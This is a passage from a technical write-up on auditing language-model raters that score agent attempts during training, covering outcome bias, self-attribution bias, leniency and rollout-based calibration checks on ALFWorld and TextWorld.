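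Accuracy also depends on what the rater sees. When Zhang and colleagues gave the rater a second attempt with the opposite result for comparison, the share of lessons from failed attempts that contained invented details fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, as judged by GPT-4o. To limit outcome bias, a prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) tells the judge to assess behaviour on its own terms and not to guess whether the attempt succeeded. The judge must also give the step number of any violation and quote the action word for word. A program can then rule out some invented violations by checking that the quoted action exists, but it can't check whether the judge ignored the likely outcome.

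### Checking ratings against unseen outcomes

An audit would compare ratings with outcomes that neither the rater nor the training process has used. To catch self-attribution bias, the audit must include the current agent's own attempts, rated the same way as in training. Repeating the audit during training would show whether ratings are rising faster than success.

The average rating minus the success rate measures overall leniency. The prediction-powered correction can remove this error from an estimate of the success rate, but it doesn't show whether the ratings can guide training. The audit has to check that by comparing the ratings of successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps on ALFWorld, Hathidara's untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling easy tasks from hard ones, but only 0.61 for telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.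 Training didn't clearly improve the second AUROC on ALFWorld, but it did on TextWorld, by 0.07 over the first three steps.

For ratings of individual steps, the audit should also compare only steps at the same position in their attempts, because failed attempts tend to run longer. These comparisons need a lot of data, since a task contributes only if the agent sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. In Hathidara's tests, only 15 to 20 tasks per agent met this condition, so the margins of error were wide.

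If the rater normally knows the outcome, hiding it during an audit tests the rater under different conditions, and showing it makes the test too easy. The auditor can instead return the agent to the situation just after the rated action and let it finish again, which produces an outcome the rater doesn't know. One continuation is weak evidence about a single action, but one from each of 400 actions can be enough to measure the rater's average error to within a few percentage points and to check whether actions rated 70% succeed about 70% of the time.

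An audit can test ratings that estimate action values by running continuations after the rated action and comparing the rating with their success rate. To test whether the rater assigns credit correctly, the audit must also run continuations after alternative actions from the same situation. Labels such as GOOD and BAD don't predict a specific success rate, so the audit can only check whether actions labelled GOOD lead to success more often than the alternatives. Both tests need an environment that can return to an earlier situation, at least for the audited sample.
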